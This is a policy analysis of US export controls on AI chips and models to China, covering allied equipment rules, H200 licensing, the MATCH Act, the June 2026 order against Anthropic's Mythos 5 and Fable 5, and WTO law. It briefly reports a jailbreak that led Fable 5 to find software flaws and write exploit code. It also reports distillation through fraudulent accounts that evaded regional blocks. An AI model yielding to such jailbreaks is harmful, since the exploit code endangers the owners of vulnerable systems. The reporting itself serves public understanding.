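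The new differential still did not last. Japan, Britain and France wanted to sell to China, and President Nixon lifted the American embargo in 1971 to help improve relations. CoCom's members abolished ChinCom the next year and had removed 41 of the 42 items by March 1975, leaving only computers. American officials had argued in 1968 that computers could help China design more efficient warheads and more accurate missiles, but Japanese and European companies were building their own advanced machines and looking for buyers. A restriction can therefore lose support even when there is no obvious way around it.

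The United States was still CoCom's strictest member in the 1970s, but it submitted about half of all requests for exceptions, which OTA attributes partly to the American lead in computers.

### How well the comparison fits AI chips

The CIA's claim that goods sold to a neighbor cannot be denied to the target depended on who the neighbor was. The Soviet Union was China's ally and had no reason to stop the trade, and Western officials could not inspect a Polish port. AI chips now reach Chinese users largely through U.S. partners such as Malaysia and Singapore. Washington can question those governments, send inspectors with their permission, and withhold the next shipment from a buyer it suspects.

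The goods are also very different. Many countries made steel, and the CIA said in 1957 that China could get from other suppliers virtually everything the United States produced. The most advanced AI chips have few makers and were in short supply in 2026, so they are more like the scarce items in the CIA's review than like steel. The 1950s evidence therefore does not show that a chip ban aimed at China must fail. It would become more relevant if a country willing to defy Washington began making comparable chips.

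Today's problem is harder in one respect, because a Chinese company can rent and use a chip that never leaves Malaysia, whereas steel in Poland was no use to China until it was shipped on.

The lesson about allies holds up better. The other suppliers lost sales under a rule that mattered more to the United States than to them, and they used exceptions for years before Britain openly abandoned it. The same could happen with chipmaking equipment if Japan and the Netherlands began approving more sales to China without changing their official rules. They would have a better excuse than Britain had, because Washington approved sales of H200s to China in 2026, whereas in 1957 it banned its own companies from all trade with China. But the foreign direct product rule gives Washington leverage over Dutch and Japanese companies that it did not have over British exporters, and this leverage does not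 depend on aid.

In 1955, the Soviet Union and its satellites bore most of the extra expense of the stricter embargo on China. Today's AI restrictions burden data centers in partner countries, and Washington needs those countries' governments to help enforce the rules.

Britain's decision also shows that making export rules uniform can make them looser. The simplest way to stop diversion through Poland would have been to ban exports of the same goods to the whole Soviet bloc, much as worldwide licensing would extend chip controls to every possible route. Britain instead applied the same rules to China and the Soviet bloc by relaxing those for China.

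## Whether governments keep a restriction aimed at one country in force

Britain and other allies broke the 1950s embargo, while the United States kept its own ban on trade with China until 1971. With AI chips, the United States itself has often relaxed the restrictions. Since April 2025, the Trump administration has blocked an Nvidia chip and then allowed it, suspended a rule on Chinese subsidiaries in return for rare earth minerals, and started licensing the H200.

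### Why a targeted restriction is easy to trade away

A country harmed by a restriction will usually offer something to have it lifted. Suppose a chip rule is worth 5 to Washington in security and Beijing offers trade concessions worth 6. Washington gains by accepting, even if it meant the rule to be permanent. This is a commitment problem. A government would benefit if others believed it would keep the rule, but they can see that it will later have a reason to lift it.

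The target country can also gain leverage by withholding something it already sells. For example, China could stop selling a mineral that American factories need, then agree to resume sales in return for relief from the chip rule.

Allies have to guess whether the rule will last. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 6 in sales by joining and gain 10 in security, but only if Washington keeps the rule too. If the Dutch government thinks there is an even chance that Washington will trade the rule away, the expected benefit is 5, which is less than the loss, so it should refuse. Chinese buyers have the same doubt about American permission to buy chips. A company that expects Washington to change its mind again has good reason to keep ordering from Huawei even while it can buy from Nvidia.

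Some of the president's supporters see this flexibility as an advantage. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary, says a country does not strengthen its negotiator by taking choices away, and cites the deal over Chinese subsidiaries as an example of what a country can gain when a rule is negotiable. The trade is sensible if the concession is worth more than the restriction, but each such trade gives China a reason to look for leverage against the next rule.

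### The H20 and the rule on subsidiaries

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July, the government said it would grant the licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to talks over rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China, so it stood to earn money from sales it had blocked in April. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

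The dispute over subsidiaries followed the same pattern more openly. The Entity List names companies individually, so a listed company could buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least half, according to its Federal Register notice. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a business and another owned 25 percent, the rule would cover that business automatically.

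China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths. Both governments shelved their measures under a truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached that autumn, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. BIS suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Under the same notice, the rule returns automatically on November 10, 2026, unless officials act to keep it suspended.

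The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the Affiliates Rule's return by two months, to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS gave no substantive reason, but the new date matches the end of the wider trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of penalties on some American firms by two months.

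The automatic return did not bind BIS, because the agency could postpone it with another notice without having to invite public comment. It may still have helped in bargaining, since China had to keep its side of the truce to get each extension.

### How many H200s China has received

The administration started allowing H200 sales to China in December 2025, after Trump met Xi. The January 2026 rule capped those sales at half of US volume and required sellers to certify that exports would not delay any American order.

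The U.S. government also earns money from these sales. Taiwan makes the chips, but they must pass through the United States for testing and face a 25 percent tariff there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing figures on November 19, 2026, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The table compares them with press reports of what happened to the chips. The first two rows include AMD's MI325X.

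| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting Beijing's permission | about 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might allow in, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips companies requested. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

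Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under its own case-by-case import licenses but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

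Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If five companies had each received 10,000 H200s, the total would have been less than 6 percent of what BIS had approved.

The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. At that earlier price, about $37,500 per chip, 600,000 chips would cost over $22 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold,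 or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not give a reason. The American decision to allow the H200 has therefore weakened the denial of chips to China much less than the approvals suggest, largely because Beijing has restricted the chip. China's caution is consistent with doubt that the permission will last. But Beijing also wanted to help its own chipmakers, and might have limited imports even if it had trusted Washington completely.

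### The November 2026 rule and the Shenzhen summit

BIS issued the rule on foreign data centers on Monday, November 16, as Trump left for Asia. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on Tuesday, and the rule took effect on Thursday, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to CNA, Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he answered, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

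The meeting did not change the chip rules. China did not mention chips in its account of the meeting, and by early December Washington had not withdrawn the new rule or offered to suspend it. The two leaders agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

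This is some evidence against the view that Washington trades away every restriction. However, the rule was less than three weeks old in early December. Washington could also relax it without changing the text, because BIS will decide case by case which data centers may keep serving Chinese customers. The members of ChinCom weakened their embargo similarly, by approving more exceptions.

The Chinese government seems to expect more bargaining. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that Xi's team needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of the administration (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favors tighter limits, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has supported selling chips to China.

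Trump also told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A policy of always withholding the newest chips is easier to keep than a permanent ban, because the government can make concessions without abandoning it. The policy fits the goal of keeping China behind, but it cannot hold Chinese companies below a fixed level of capability, because they can get any particular chip by waiting.

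### What allied suppliers restrict

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019. In 2023 it extended the limits to the best of the older deep ultraviolet machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Japan has required licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers its exporters need a permit to supply. South Korea has mostly kept to internationally agreed lists, and the limits on the high-bandwidth memory Samsung and SK Hynix may sell to China come from American law.

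CSIS found that most allies could legally do more. The Dutch controls rely on a European Union law that lets member countries restrict extra items on public security grounds. Dutch law can stop an ASML machine from leaving the Netherlands, but unlike the foreign direct product rule, it cannot control the chips that a foreign factory makes with such a machine.

The remaining gap is large. Chinese firms accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI chips, although only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent.

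Washington has sometimes closed such gaps by negotiation. During Trump's first term, American officials showed an intelligence assessment to the Dutch government, which then let the license for an extreme ultraviolet machine bound for China lapse. Washington later claimed licensing authority over two models of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, then gave it up in September 2024, after the Dutch had updated their own controls. Amuse on X cites both cases as proof that the president needs no new law. In both, the Dutch government acted only after American pressure, so it might relax its rules if the pressure stopped.

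### How the MATCH Act would press the allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set Japan and the Netherlands a deadline for adopting controls comparable to American ones. The bill would cover most of the DUV machines that ASML may still sell to China. The Senate version gives allies 150 days, which Washington could extend once by up to 90, while the House version gives them 240. If they miss the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their companies' machines.

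The Senate version may let an administration avoid acting. Officials must first certify that an ally has not complied, that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would do material harm. An administration that wanted to protect a trade deal could decline to certify any of these. The House version is stricter because it forbids using a waiver to accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect.

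Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). His government has lobbied to remove the bill from the annual defense package, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. ASML has a lot to lose, as China provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

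Negotiators in Congress have already softened one part of the bill, Eastland reports. It would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but now it would require them to get American permission. An outright ban could have backfired. One lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that a Chinese competitor might have hired ASML's local staff and taken the machines apart to learn from them.

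The MATCH Act would probably bring more suppliers under the same rules, but through pressure rather than agreement, and in Verdier's model pressure makes cheating more likely. The allies could also fairly complain about unequal sacrifice, because the accompanying bill on chip sales would ban only Blackwell-class chips. Nvidia might still be able to sell China the H200, while ASML would lose sales of machines much older than the H200.

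### Whether rules that cover more countries last longer

The AI Diffusion Rule covered the whole world, but the US government abandoned it before enforcing it. Covering more countries created more opponents, including allies and American companies that had no interest in selling to China. Wider coverage also gives the government more exemptions it can trade, since each country that wants one can offer something in return.

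A wider rule can last longer if several governments have to agree before anyone can relax it. The United States had to persuade the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group before it could exempt India from the group's rule, but it could suspend the rule on Chinese subsidiaries by publishing a notice. The need for consent helps only if members would lose something by leaving. ChinCom also required unanimous agreement, but Britain left without any penalty.

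### Whether Congress or a treaty could bind the president

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act into the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales, letting Congress block licenses, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

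A ban in a statute is harder to trade away than an agency's rule, because the president would need a majority in both chambers of Congress to repeal it. But the ban may be short-lived. If the law took effect in December 2026, an 18-month ban could end in June 2028, before the earliest date at which Trump has suggested selling Blackwells to China. The ban would then mainly guard against Trump deciding to sell them sooner.

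Congressional review of licenses is a weaker check on the president than a statutory ban, which he needs votes in Congress to lift. For arms sales, the president can veto a resolution to block a sale, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Trump vetoed three such resolutions on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override any of them. If chip licenses worked the same way, opponents of a license would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

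Neither device works without officials willing to enforce it. The Business Times points out that "statutes the executive implements reluctantly tend to bend". The unused Battle Act had the same weakness in the 1950s. Publishing the licensing figures may help a little by making lax enforcement embarrassing. But the House committee published them in November, months after BIS had approved the chips.

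Binding the president could also leave American manufacturers short of rare earths for much longer. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act is probably "a pretty big red line for China". If China answered with new rare earth controls, Trump could not simply suspend the law as he suspended the subsidiaries rule, and the shortages would test whether the restriction lasts. The bills had stalled for more than a year before the scandal involving Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. Support for them may fade, but once enacted, a statute would stay in force unless Congress repealed it or it reached an end date.

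If the suppliers signed a treaty, a US government that relaxed the rule would be breaking a promise to Japan and the Netherlands as well as changing its own policy. That might reassure allies who fear that American companies will win back the sales they gave up. But a treaty would bind a president less than it seems, because in practice presidents can withdraw from treaties without a vote in Congress, as Trump did in 2019 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia.

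## Whether access to AI models can be denied by nationality

The chip bills before Congress would not stop anyone abroad from using a finished American model over the internet. In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to do that with two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by barring all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

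### How a model crosses a border

Someone who copies a model's weights, legally or by theft, can run the model on their own chips. This is the closest thing to an ordinary export, because a file moves from one place to another. A regulator would have to check who receives the file, where they keep it and how well they protect it. If even one copy reaches the wrong person, nobody can recall it.

People can also use a model over the internet while its weights stay on American servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls this "access to capability rather than possession of technology". To restrict it by nationality, a company would have to know who is using the model, their citizenship and whether they are passing the answers to somebody else. However, the company can cut off this access at any time, which it can't do with a copied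 file.

A lab can distill a model without having its weights or lasting access to it. The lab sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Checking customers' nationality does little good if a customer with a permitted nationality works for the lab or sells it the answers. The company providing the model therefore has to look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions.

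R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints and officials can track goods by serial number. That is a good objection to controls on model weights, which can be copied. It is less convincing as an objection to controls on models used over the internet, because a few companies run the strongest ones and every request passes through their computers.

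### The order of June 12

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public and passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models within hours.

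The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5 that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

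Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. When it later tested other models on the same task, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could already get from a Chinese company.

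On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of US organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Commerce lifted the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In return for an end to the nationality rule, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access for testing and trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests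 more often. These safeguards apply to all users, and none of the published terms requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. But it applied to every foreign national, meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order applied regardless of location, so it barred a Canadian nurse in Seattle but did not itself bar an American student in Shanghai.

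Websites commonly guess a user's location from their internet address, but that would not have helped with either person. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. If Anthropic had left the models on, every foreign user it missed could have been a violation. Reddie suggests that turning everything off may also have served a political purpose by making the harm from the order very visible. Even so, it is hard to see how else Anthropic could have complied that evening.

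With more time, a company could ask users for passports, much as online banks do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. But if a model had 100 million foreign users and passport checks caught 99 percent of them, a million would still have access. A determined intelligence service would probably be among them, because it can obtain false documents or pay an American to open an account.

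The order was therefore both too wide and too narrow. It reached far more people than the worldwide chip rules would have, since those did not restrict what foreigners in the United States could use. But it covered only one supplier, Anthropic. A user who lost Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government, but it did so at the government's request, not under an export order.

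### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for finding such a risk, but says nobody had used these grounds to restrict every foreigner.

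The order also depended on a disputed idea of what an export is. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. But someone chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that this held as long as foreign users could not download the software or otherwise receive its code or controlled technology.

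Commerce could answer that distillation makes using a model much the same as receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would succeed, and compares the problem to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. An expert can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make giving a foreigner access to a model a deemed export. The comparison would be weaker if distillation proved easy, because a lab could then get much of the value of the weights just by asking the model questions.

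Rozenshtein also raises the theory that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Working code for a cyberattack could qualify, and the user plainly receives it. But this theory would better support a ban on particular answers than a ban on the whole model, and the letter named the models.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, but the November rule on rented chips revived the same dispute about remote access.

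### The short life of the control on weights

Export law fits a model's weights better than its answers, because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights would have had little effect on ordinary users in June, because they never received the weights. Rozenshtein notes that such a control would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

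The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send many countries the weights of private models trained with at least 10^26 operations. This covered some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send their weights to most places if they met security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told cloud companies to check where a customer or its parent was based before helping it train such a model.

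The rule exempted private models that were weaker than the best open-weight ones, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. This made sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that the control on a model would lapse once an open-weight model overtook it. If the best open-weight model trailed the best private one by six months, the United States could protect each new model's weights for about six months.

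BIS never enforced its control on model weights and dropped it in November 2026, but American companies still have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. They have no such reason to turn away foreign customers who only want to use the models, so a control on weights cannot replace a control on access.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and the French company Mistral have done. The strongest open models are Chinese. A person who has downloaded one can run it without an account, and no government can switch it off remotely.

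These models limit what the United States can deny, but the best Chinese ones trailed American models by about four to nine months in 2026. Kimi K3 was well behind at cyberattack tasks, although the earlier Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings that led to the June order. A ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 might therefore have kept something valuable from foreign users for several months, while a ban on a two-year-old model would keep almost nothing from them.

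Defenders who get a model six months before attackers have anything similar can use that head start to find and repair flaws in banks and power grids. The head start is much less useful to a government that wants to keep an ability from China permanently.

American restrictions could also make the alternatives more popular. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. A hospital in Brazil that had built its software on Fable 5 lost the model without warning for nearly three weeks, over a dispute that didn't involve Brazil. It would have good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup.

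The US government has done little about open models. According to Park (2026), in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, the voluntary testing program for new models that it described to companies in August does not cover open ones. In 2025, members of Congress proposed keeping DeepSeek off government devices, and one Senate bill would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Such laws might protect American users from hidden flaws or reduce Chinese companies' sales. They would not keep the models from China, which already has them, or from other countries that chose to allow them. To stop the supply, the United States would have to persuade China and France to stop publishing weights.

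### Learning from another model's answers

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet it says Chinese labs have used Claude to train their own models. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. One such account would look ordinary on its own, so the company has to find the links between accounts.

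The accusation rests on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the labs it named. Even if the numbers are right, they do not show how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation passes on only what appears in a model's answers, and a lab still needs chips and skilled staff to use them. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag. If so, selling access to a model gives rivals some help in catching up, even when the weights are secure.

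Companies can make distillation harder without knowing a user's nationality. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 sends some requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, so a lab making those requests would be learning from a weaker model. This would also stop an American startup from copying the model, and Anthropic presumably has no objection to that.

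### Checking a few hundred customers instead of millions

Supporters of access controls can reply that June was a bad test, because the government gave Anthropic no time to prepare and applied the rule to a model meant for the public. By contrast, only about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos in early June. A company can examine that many organizations individually, require them to control their own accounts, and cut off any that break the rules.

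In its June 26 letter, Commerce approved particular organizations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to verify users' employers but not their nationalities. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Mythos 5.1. It limited the September 1 release to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

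Regional blocking can help with models sold more widely. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, a test similar to the one BIS uses for chips. The fraudulent accounts show that a well-funded lab can get around such blocks. But the blocks make access less reliable, and a Chinese bank or carmaker would struggle to build a product on accounts that could be closed at any time.

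A short list of approved customers protects only the restricted version of a model. Fable 5, the public version, has the same underlying abilities as the restricted Mythos 5, so keeping those abilities from the public depends on Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A government that wanted more certainty would have to keep the public version off the market too, which would do great harm to the company and its customers.

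Someone also has to decide who goes on the list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the GPT-5.6 restrictions that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The organizations that Commerce approved for Mythos 5 on June 26 were all American, and four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners.

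## The objection that such rules discriminate

American chip rules treat countries differently. A German company can buy an Nvidia H200 without a license, while a Chinese company needs one. People who call this discrimination may mean that it breaks trade law, that it is unfair, or that it makes other governments less willing to help enforce the rules. These complaints need separate answers, because a lawful rule can still cause resentment, and governments that need American chips may help enforce a rule they consider unfair.

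### What trade law says about export bans

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Article I requires "most-favored-nation" treatment, meaning any advantage a member gives to goods bound for one country must also go to similar goods bound for every other member. Article XI forbids export restrictions other than duties and taxes, including restrictions imposed through export licenses.

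Panels in GATT and WTO disputes have read Article XI strictly. In 1988, a panel found that Japan had restricted its chip exports simply by taking up to three months to issue licenses. A later panel held that any licensing system restricts trade if officials are free to refuse a license. The January 2026 rule goes further than licensing, because its cap on H200 shipments to China looks very much like a quota.

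Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026) nevertheless describes China's case as a close call. No panel has applied either article to export controls imposed for security reasons. The nearest precedent is from 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing aimed at Eastern Europe. It argued that if goods could be banned for adding to "war potential", practically anything could be banned. GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 under the treaty's national security exception, without deciding whether the United States had broken Article I.

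### How panels have read the security exception

The exception, Article XXI, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations" and trade in arms or in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The United States has long maintained that the words "which it considers" let each government alone decide whether the exception applies to it.

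A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided for itself that an emergency existed, partly because the United Nations General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict between the two countries. It then checked that Russia was claiming a security interest in good faith and that the restrictions were at least a plausible way to protect it. The panel left Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary, and so ruled in Russia's favor.

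The panel also warned governments not to relabel trade interests as security interests. That could hurt the United States, which earns money from H200 sales to China and has said it wants to stay ahead in computing. But the panel also accepted Russian restrictions on goods traveling through Belarus, which were meant to stop people from evading an earlier import ban. If Washington could justify its controls on China, it could probably justify licenses for Malaysia too, as a way to prevent diversion.

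In December 2022 the United States lost two sets of cases in which it had invoked national security. Third World Network, a group that follows trade policy for developing countries, reported that panels found the American steel and aluminum tariffs broke Article I and were not imposed during an emergency. In a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, a panel defined an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between countries. Kim (2025), writing mainly about American chip subsidies, reads the cases as requiring war or a complete severance of relations. That seems too strict, because the 2019 panel's definition included "heightened tension or crisis". Washington would still struggle to prove an emergency in its relations with a country whose leader President Trump met in November 2026 to plan a stable relationship.

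Jaffe thinks the clause on military supply is a better defense because it does not require an emergency, though no panel has interpreted it yet. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda has proposed considering how likely the goods are to reach an army, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension between the countries. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban, which would support the American case. But *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* treats the words "for the purpose of" as a test that guards against abuse, and a chip that ByteDance uses to generate videos might not pass it.

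### Why China's complaint has gone nowhere

China brought its WTO complaint in December 2022 and has revised it three times, most recently in January 2025. The United States agreed to talks but said the WTO had no power to review questions of national security. By April 2026 the dispute had not reached a panel, and the US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending.

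A WTO ruling in China's favour might have little effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. According to Kobayashi, the United States did this with all four rulings in *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*. It also said it would keep its steel and aluminium tariffs and would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (USTR (2022)).

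Trade law therefore does little to restrain the chip controls. China may still find the complaint useful, because it lets Chinese officials call the controls illegal without risking a ruling that they are legal. A ruling might also limit China's own options. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States alone, and it would probably need the same security exception to defend that ban.

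### China's case that the rules are unfair

Chinese officials say the controls are meant to hold back China's development, and that security is a pretext. In its WTO complaint, China quotes an American statute that makes preserving "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing" a goal of export policy, and says the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. The United States had to go outside the Wassenaar Arrangement to target China, because the arrangement's members agreed not to direct it against any state.

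The Chinese government also presents itself as defending other countries. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry said the guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI (SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*). After the November 2026 rule, the foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

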